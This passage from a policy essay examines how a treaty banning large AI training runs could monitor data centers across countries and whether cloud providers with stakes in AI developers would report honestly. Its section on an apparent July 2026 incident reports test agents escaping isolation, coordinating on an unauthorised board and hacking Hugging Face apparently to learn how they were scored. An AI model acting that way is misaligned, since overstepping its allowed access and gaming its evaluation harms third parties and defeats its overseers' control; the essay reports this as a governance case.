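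These precautions conflict with Article V, which pushes states to gather their chips in fewer places and to register each location. A government under missile attack would worry about who else might see the register. The conflict is only partial, because each new site would probably still be large enough to monitor. The National also points out that splitting a cluster can reduce its performance in large training runs, which would be an advantage under a ban.

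Article XII allows Parties to destroy AI hardware as a last resort, and Scher and colleagues argue that this threat discourages cheating. But tunnels and interceptors built to stop Iranian missiles would also protect the chips from an attack meant to enforce the ban. The more a host fortifies its data centers, the more the coalition has to rely on inspectors inside them or on a way to disable the chips remotely.

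### The CLOUD Act and European data

Governments disputed legal control of foreign data centers long before anyone proposed a training ban. In 2013, American investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, and Microsoft refused to hand them over. Congress ended the dispute in 2018 with the CLOUD Act, which requires American providers to produce data under their control, wherever they store it, if investigators have a valid warrant or other legal order. A provider can ask a court to cancel some orders that conflict with foreign law.

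A provider can face an American order to disclose personal data and a European rule against disclosing it. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, a foreign court's order to hand over personal data is normally enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement.

In June 2025, during a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing, a senator asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the American government without France's agreement. He said he couldn't, but that it had never happened.

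The same reach could help enforce a training ban. The CLOUD Act is meant for criminal investigations, so it wouldn't support routine monitoring, but Congress could pass a similar law for records of chip-hours. The United States could then learn how much computing an American provider's customers used in Abu Dhabi or Frankfurt, even if the host government objected. The law still wouldn't let it install power sensors in a foreign data center. China would also be getting the records from the American government, which it distrusts.

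### Inspectors in a sovereign cloud

Some European customers now want a sovereign cloud, a service designed to keep data and operations under the law of one country or region and out of foreign governments' control. Amazon opened its European Sovereign Cloud in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. It is separate from Amazon's other cloud regions, German companies run it with staff who live in the EU, and Amazon says it could keep working if cut off from the rest of the world. The American parent company still owns it, so critics doubt that it is beyond the reach of American law.

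French rules for the most sensitive public data go further by limiting foreign ownership of the provider. Two French-controlled companies were set up to meet those rules, Bleu using Microsoft technology and S3NS using Google's. The provider's home state is then France, but the United States keeps some influence through software updates and chip exports.

In October 2025, the European Commission published a framework that grades cloud services for sovereignty from 0 to 4. A service at the highest grade is subject only to EU law and has no critical suppliers outside the EU. A service that relies on Nvidia chips could not easily qualify for that grade. The Commission's plan for a Cloud and AI Development Act, announced in April 2025, aimed to at least triple the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years and to secure EU-based cloud services for the most critical uses.

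Admitting American and Chinese inspectors to a sovereign cloud, which is meant to limit foreign access, would create less legal conflict than it appears to. If European states ratified the treaty, inspectors would enter under an international agreement, as Article 48 requires. European customers mostly object to foreign orders that are secret or one-sided, and a published inspection procedure would be neither.

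The practical conflict depends on what inspectors see. They could count chips and read power meters without opening customers' files. For a run above the Monitored Threshold, however, the CTB would see the code and data and might pass them to Washington and Beijing. A customer who had paid extra to keep its data away from the American government wouldn't accept that. Sovereign clouds could therefore be declared as sites for inference and small training jobs, with larger jobs run elsewhere.

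Europe could also supply its own inspectors. Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, was inspecting nuclear sites long before most of its members accepted IAEA checks, and the two bodies now work together. A European inspectorate could read the sensitive code, while American and Chinese inspectors checked the sensors and watched how the Europeans worked. The draft agreement would have to change to allow this, because it accepts only American and Chinese signatures on a monitored run.

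### Chinese clouds at home and abroad

An agreement between the United States and China would have to cover Chinese clouds as thoroughly as American ones. In China, a data center's host state is nearly always its operator's home state too. Chinese companies operate even the American-branded clouds there. Sinnet and NWCD operate Amazon's two cloud regions in mainland China, and 21Vianet operates Microsoft's. China would declare all of these sites, and the United States would gain little control over them by giving orders to Amazon.

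China's 2021 Data Security Law also forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. Beijing could approve treaty inspections in advance, much as European states could by ratifying the agreement. Without a general approval, local officials could delay every request for a usage record until long after a forbidden training run had finished.

Chinese providers also operate data centers outside China. Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei have cloud regions in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and elsewhere. Alibaba also has data centers in California and Virginia, which the United States, as the host country, would have to declare. Many governments distrust Chinese providers because China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires companies to support intelligence work. A similar concern led French senators to question Microsoft.

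Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. In June 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there. If each server had eight H100s, the engineers could have reached 10^24 FLOP in about five days. In a case like this, Malaysia would declare the servers, but it would have no record of the data arriving, and China wouldn't see the computing.

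The United States and China might both be tempted to use foreign data centers to evade the ban. The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that a Party could secretly move its research to a non-Party country that nobody monitors. This would be harder if both countries listed their overseas clusters, especially if the lists included rented chips. The United States couldn't rely on export licences to control a site with Huawei chips, because China would decide whether to supply them.

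### Taiwan and other unusual cases

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but it probably couldn't join the agreement as an ordinary Party, because the People's Republic of China claims it as a province and most governments don't recognise it as a state. Read literally, the draft would then deny Taiwan AI chips and the machines to make them, which would stop the industry that the coalition most needs to supervise.

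Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States, and it has said it considers itself bound by the principles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It could similarly declare that it follows the training ban and open its data centers and chip factories to inspection.

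The nuclear arrangement has worked for more than fifty years, but inspections alone weren't enough. Taiwan ran a secret nuclear weapons programme until 1988, when a senior scientist defected to the United States, which forced Taiwan to close the programme. The United States could do this because Taiwan depended on it for nuclear fuel and protection.

Choosing the inspectors is the harder problem under a training ban. The IAEA can send people of many nationalities, but Article IV requires an official from Beijing to approve monitored runs on site. Taiwan's government would be very unlikely to accept such an official, and would have equally strong reasons to withhold its register from a body that must share everything with China. CTB staff from other countries could do the inspections and give both powers only the results. The simplest solution for training would be to forbid runs above the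 Monitored Threshold in Taiwan, leaving its chips free for inference.

The same kind of agreement could suit a Gulf state willing to admit inspectors but not to join. The agreement would have to provide access at any hour and a way to switch the chips off, and the host would have to depend on the coalition for something it couldn't easily replace.

### A coalition without every state

Some states will probably refuse both membership and a special arrangement. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that the ban can still work if the coalition controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. A non-Party would struggle to replace Nvidia's designs, TSMC's factories and ASML's machines. Its companies could rent chips in Party states, but only under monitoring. It could also face trade restrictions, including import bans on AI services, until it joined and gained access to the coalition's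 computing. The team insists, however, that countries with very large numbers of chips must join the coalition.

The argument is strong for a country with few chips, but weaker for one with a large campus. The team expects the chips of non-Parties to wear out and become obsolete. At the failure rates estimated earlier for a site with 100,000 chips, 3 to 8 percent of chips would need repair or replacement each year. An owner of 140,000 H100s who could fix none of them would still have about 92,000 to 120,000 after five years, enough to reach the Strict Threshold in about three hours. Chips would also become obsolete more slowly, because Article VIII restricts research into better ones.

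Companies might move computing out of the coalition before the agreement took effect and every chip transfer needed approval. Negotiations could last for years, which would give them plenty of warning. The need for data centers to house the chips would limit how much they could move. Just Security cites a model in which connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months in the UAE before the war and two years in the United States. Governments could reduce the risk by freezing large chip exports to undecided countries as soon as serious talks began. The July rule instead allows large exports to the UAE, where Just Security says companies like G42 can now buy millions of chips.

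Hosts also have a reasonable complaint about the council, on which they would have no vote. The UAE, Germany or Malaysia would have to admit inspectors from two powers, each of which can block a challenge inspection on its own territory. In return, hosts wouldn't have to contribute to the coalition's regular budget, which council members pay under Article III, but that is small compensation for a country with billions of dollars' worth of data centers.

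The council decides by consensus, so giving every important host a seat would let each of them block decisions. A host could instead get a vote on the details of inspections in its territory, such as routes, escorts and the nationality of inspectors, but no power to stop the inspections. Smaller states would have more reason to agree to this if the United States and China also gave up their vetoes over inspections of themselves.

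### Whether the states will agree

The sixth premise is that the states concerned will allow their data centers to be monitored. If the United States and China both join, this premise is reasonable for most commercial sites on their own soil. It is also plausible for host countries that depend on one of them for chips, if the hosts get some say in how inspections work. European sovereign clouds could probably accept meters and chip counts, but not sharing customers' code with Washington and Beijing.

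The premise is weakest for a large campus in a state that has not joined the ban. The home state could order its company to shut the campus down, but nobody could make the host admit inspectors or return the chips without serious pressure or force. The best time to get the host's consent is before the chips arrive, when the state that licenses their export can still refuse to send them.

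## Whether the provider can be trusted to report on itself

Even where a host country agrees to monitoring, the company that runs a data center supplies most of the routine information about it, including serial numbers, customers' names and chip-hours. The largest providers have a financial interest in what those records show, because they train AI models and own stakes in AI companies that rent their chips.

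### Shareholders, landlords and rivals

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) values Amazon's stake at about $161 billion and Google's at about $147 billion. Microsoft's share of OpenAI fell from 25 percent in June to 24 percent in September, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Amazon has also invested $50 billion in OpenAI, according to the Financial Times, as cited in 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*.

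| Provider | Its own models | Stake in Anthropic | Stake in OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nova | 14.6% | about 5% |
| Google | Gemini | 13.4% | none known |
| Microsoft | MAI | bought shares alongside the IPO | 24% |

Anthropic's prospectus says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". Amazon's and Google's shares carry no voting rights, so neither company can tell Anthropic what to train, but both gain when Anthropic's models sell.

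All of these stakes are below the 25 percent at which American banking rules start to treat someone as an owner. Amazon's would reach only 23.6 percent even if it converted all its notes into shares. A treaty that copied the banking test would therefore treat these providers and developers as unrelated. A better test would count any stake above, say, 1 percent, and any customer that brings in at least a tenth of the provider's revenue. American accounting rules already make listed companies disclose customers of that size. According to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026), OpenAI brought in $10 billion, about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue, in the quarter to September, so it would qualify.

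### What an honest report would cost

A provider's reasons to lie depend on whose job it is reporting.

| Whose job it is | Example | What the provider risks by reporting a forbidden run |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's | A startup renting from Amazon | One customer's rent |
| A part-owned company's | Anthropic on Google's chips | A very large customer and the value of its shares |
| A dominant tenant's | Microsoft at CoreWeave | Most of its income |
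| Its own | Gemini on Google's chips | Its own product, and punishment |

A training run at the Strict Threshold by an unaffiliated customer would earn the provider about $770,000. Google Cloud took in $30.7 billion in one quarter, so Google has little financial reason to protect such a customer, but it might not bother to look closely at what the customer is doing.

A provider has much more at stake when it owns part of the customer. If news of a violation cut Anthropic's value by just 1 percent, Google would lose almost $1.5 billion, about 1,900 times the rent from that run. Anthropic has also committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, "regardless of actual usage". That wording might reduce the providers' losses, since Anthropic would owe the money even if its chips stood idle. But a customer whose service has been cut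 off may be unwilling or unable to pay. At the end of September, OpenAI owed Microsoft $7.2 billion for past business.

Neoclouds can be under even more pressure without owning any stake in their customers. According to CoreWeave's 2025 prospectus, Microsoft accounted for 62 percent of the company's 2024 revenue, and its two largest customers together accounted for 77 percent. CoreWeave has since signed large contracts with OpenAI and Meta, so these percentages will have changed. A company that depends this heavily on one customer might not survive reporting that customer, and it usually has debts to repay on its chips.

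When a provider trains its own model, there isn't even an invoice, and the provider writes both sides of the record.

Rivalry can also lead a provider to raise false alarms about its customers. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud companies may favour their own computing needs, or those of Anthropic's competitors they have invested in, and may learn things about Anthropic that help their own products. A provider with the power to flag suspicious jobs could delay a competitor's permitted work for days by asking for explanations. The rules therefore have to guard against unfounded flags as well as reports that wrongly clear a job.

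### Why regulators would still want providers' help

Providers hold the records, and nobody else could collect them as quickly. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, argued just before President Biden's 2023 order that cloud companies already meet strict audit requirements because banks are among their customers. It added that the United States has more than 4,000 banks but only a handful of cloud companies that matter for AI, which makes enforcement more practical.

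The biggest providers also have a lot to lose by lying. Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, had revenue of $33.2 billion in the quarter when OpenAI brought the whole company $10 billion. If Microsoft could lose its licence to run AI chips over a false report, lying to protect OpenAI would be a bad risk. This argument is much weaker for a neocloud with one main tenant, and it depends on somebody being able to catch the lie. It also fails if the provider's own government ordered the false report.

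### Cutting off a customer

Providers can already cut off a customer, as Microsoft did to Unit 8200 and Nayara Energy. According to Heim and colleagues, there are still no formal rules on who may use how much compute, no channel between providers and regulators, and no clear division of authority between the two. They also want customers to be able to appeal and fix problems.

A provider with a conflict of interest shouldn't have to decide whether to suspend its own investment. The approval for a monitored run could set a computation limit, and the provider's software would stop the job when it reached that limit. Under Article IV of the draft agreement, the CTB can also order a pause if a run produces worrying capabilities. The provider would carry out the order but wouldn't judge whether it was justified.

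Closing a whole account would often be too drastic. If a large AI company broke the rules in one cluster, cutting off all its chips would also end the services that hospitals and shops buy from it. The provider could instead disconnect the fast links between the chips in that cluster and leave the company's inference running elsewhere. Providers would also need protection from lawsuits, as American banks have. A customer can't successfully sue a bank for reporting suspicious activity, and the bank may not tell the customer about the report.

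### TD Bank

Banks have had decades to learn to monitor their paying customers, and some still fail badly. In October 2024, TD Bank, the American arm of a Canadian bank, became the first US bank to plead guilty to conspiracy to commit money laundering. According to the Justice Department, three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023. One network gave employees over $57,000 in gift cards to keep its transactions going.

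TD Bank had the records it needed, but from January 2018 to April 2024 it left 92 percent of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, out of its automatic monitoring. Managers kept the compliance budget flat while profits and risks grew, even though regulators and the bank's own auditors repeatedly raised concerns. The bank paid about $3 billion in penalties and accepted an outside monitor and a limit on its American assets.

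The case shows that a company can neglect its duty just by choosing what its software examines, though one case can't show how often banks fail. A cloud provider's task is in some ways easier than a bank's, since chip-hours are easier to count than motives are to judge. But a provider could still neglect it by leaving a few internal clusters out of its detection system to save money. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers might report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, which would protect customers' privacy. Under a training ban, that would give a part-owner the same freedom not to look. Reports should cover every chip in a declared site, and the CTB should decide where the detectors go.

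Penalties can't make up for weak detection. Suppose that hiding a forbidden run would save Google the $1.5 billion in share value calculated above. With a 10 percent chance of being caught, the fine would have to be about $15 billion to deter it. At 95 percent, a little over $1.5 billion would be enough. Outside checks therefore do more to keep a provider honest than heavier fines. Still, one useful penalty, similar to the limit on TD Bank's assets, could be to bar a provider that files false reports from installing more chips.

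### Regulating the providers

Heim and colleagues write that cloud providers aren't neutral, because they set prices, choose customers and offer some of them better service than others. The researchers recommend spot checks, a registry of chip sales to compare with what providers declare, and possibly licences like those for operators of other critical infrastructure.

Heim and colleagues single out cases in which the provider and the developer are the same company or close partners. Both then profit from rapid progress in AI, so they have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting". Heim and colleagues want extra outside scrutiny and reporting for these companies, and a whistleblower scheme. In the longer term, they favour rules that keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers, with operating licences or access to new chips as leverage. Governments could also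 use antitrust law to limit such partnerships.

Separating the companies would be slow. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into these partnerships in January 2024, and the ownership stakes have become enormous since then. Lina Khan, who led the agency at the time, told Axios in November 2026 that they create "the deep kind of conflicts" regulators had worried about. Forced sales also wouldn't address Google's own models. Extra scrutiny could start on the first day of a ban. Inspectors could re-run a larger share of jobs from the provider and companies it partly owns than from other customers, while still checking enough of the other customers' jobs that a provider couldn't hide its own run under a customer's name.

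### When the operator doesn't know

All of these remedies assume that the company knows what its chips are doing, but in July 2026 OpenAI did not. It was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Between 11 and 13 July, a large group of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

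METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated afterwards and found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed to be aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

If OpenAI had filed a workload report on 12 July, it could have declared an isolated security test in good faith. It would have been right that the chips were running inference but wrong that the test was isolated. A cloud provider relying on its customer's description would have repeated the mistake.

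The case involved hacking, not training, but such a delay would matter just as much under a ban. OpenAI discovered the attack a week after it ended, which is enough time for 100,000 H100s to complete about 60 training runs at the Strict Threshold. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion because it was the victim, but a secret training run has no victim to report it.

Fines and whistleblowers do little when a provider misreports out of ignorance, because no one is lying or has a secret to reveal. Power sensors and repeat runs work whether the operator is dishonest or mistaken, which is another reason to prefer them. Companies also need a reason to report their own mistakes, since an operator that finds an unexplained job might otherwise decide that deleting the logs is safest. Under Article IV, a state that discovers an oversized run must halt it and report it to the CTB. National law could spare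 a company punishment for an honest mistake that it reports within, say, 24 hours.

### What providers would gain and lose

A ban would stop cloud providers from selling computing for AI training but let them keep selling it for inference. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which roughly $5 billion went to research and development, including training. Inference has probably become a larger share of spending since then as sales have grown, but providers would still lose a lot of revenue.

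Inference would continue under a training ban, and providers would still earn money from it by renting out chips and taking a fee when customers buy a model through their marketplaces. Those marketplaces brought in about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A provider with a healthy inference business has a reason to protect its licence by reporting honestly.

Inference used for AI research is the exception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is for its models to help build better ones, and that it will lose to its rivals if they don't. Under a ban, a developer that believed this would have a strong reason to move its research into inference, and the provider could report the work honestly and be paid as usual.

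Providers would also have a reason to protect customers who owe them money. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and its cash at $131 billion. If a ban undermined the growth that was supposed to fund those commitments, providers might not be paid, and they would be tempted to overlook violations that kept the customer solvent.

### Compensation and the largest companies

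Paying owners for their losses could reduce the temptation. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States might base the consolidation of chips on the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which lets the government take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. They also propose that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that nobody repairs them for use at an unmonitored site.

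The clause fits small owners best. At 2025 prices, the 24 H100s in a shared hall would cost about $720,000. If clusters too small to stay in place held 1 percent of the world's AI computing, buying them all at the same price per H100-equivalent would cost about $13 billion.

The large companies would lose far more. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77 percent from the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of that pays for ordinary cloud services, but if a ban wiped out even a fifth of the value, they would lose $145 billion on a single year's investment.

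The government probably wouldn't have to compensate the owners, because they could go on using their data centers for inference. In *Penn Central* (1978), the Supreme Court decided that New York owed nothing to the owner of Grand Central Terminal for refusing permission to build an office tower above it, partly because the owner could keep using the station as before. Owners would have a stronger claim for chips that the CTB ordered them to switch off permanently. Congress could still choose to pay something, spread the payments over several years, and stop them if a provider filed a false report.

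Large providers might also gain from the ban. Those that took in small owners' relocated chips could charge the owners for space and power. Article VI lets the Executive Council limit how many AI chips factories make each year, which would make it harder for a newcomer to build a rival cloud and make existing chips more valuable. Interconnected warned in 2023 that even customer checks would help the biggest providers get bigger, and noted that Microsoft and OpenAI had promoted the idea. Heim and colleagues expected little effect on competition because their rules would apply only to very large customers and providers. The ban's limit of 16 H100-equivalents would affect much smaller ones too, so their reasoning doesn't apply to it.

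Concentrating AI services in a few providers would make monitoring easier, because inspectors would deal with fewer companies. But a government would hesitate to shut down a provider that housed a third of the country's AI services, and the provider would know it. Regulating what large sites charge small owners, and letting those owners choose between at least two hosts, would limit the damage somewhat.

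### The voluntary checks of September 2026

AI companies have recently accepted some outside scrutiny. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, ANI reported. Amodei also proposed that the industry coordinate the pace of development, but Mowshowitz interprets the October filing to mean that Anthropic will do so only if its competitors do too.

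On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Nobody can enforce it in court. Google was the only one of the three largest American cloud providers to sign.

Embedded evaluators could be useful under a ban, because they would know a company's systems and staff before any treaty inspector arrived. They might also spot a problem like the July attack sooner. METR's findings came out 44 days after the attack ended, and an evaluator already inside the company could have started investigating at once. But these evaluators study models and safety practices, while a ban requires people to count chips and check workload reports, at the cloud provider as well as at the developer.

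It also matters who pays the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a random half, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and re-checked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The CTB could do the same by choosing the auditors itself and paying them from a fee charged per chip. An auditor chosen by Google would also do little to reassure the Chinese government.

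### How far a provider's word goes

The seventh premise, that the provider will report truthfully, is reasonable when a large provider reports on an unrelated customer, because it has little to gain by lying and a valuable business to protect. The premise is weak when the provider reports on companies it partly owns or on dominant tenants, and nobody should rely on it for the provider's own training. Even an honest provider can be wrong about what its chips are doing. The provider's records are worth having as claims for inspectors to test, provided the inspectors don't depend on the provider for their pay, instruments or choice of what to examine.
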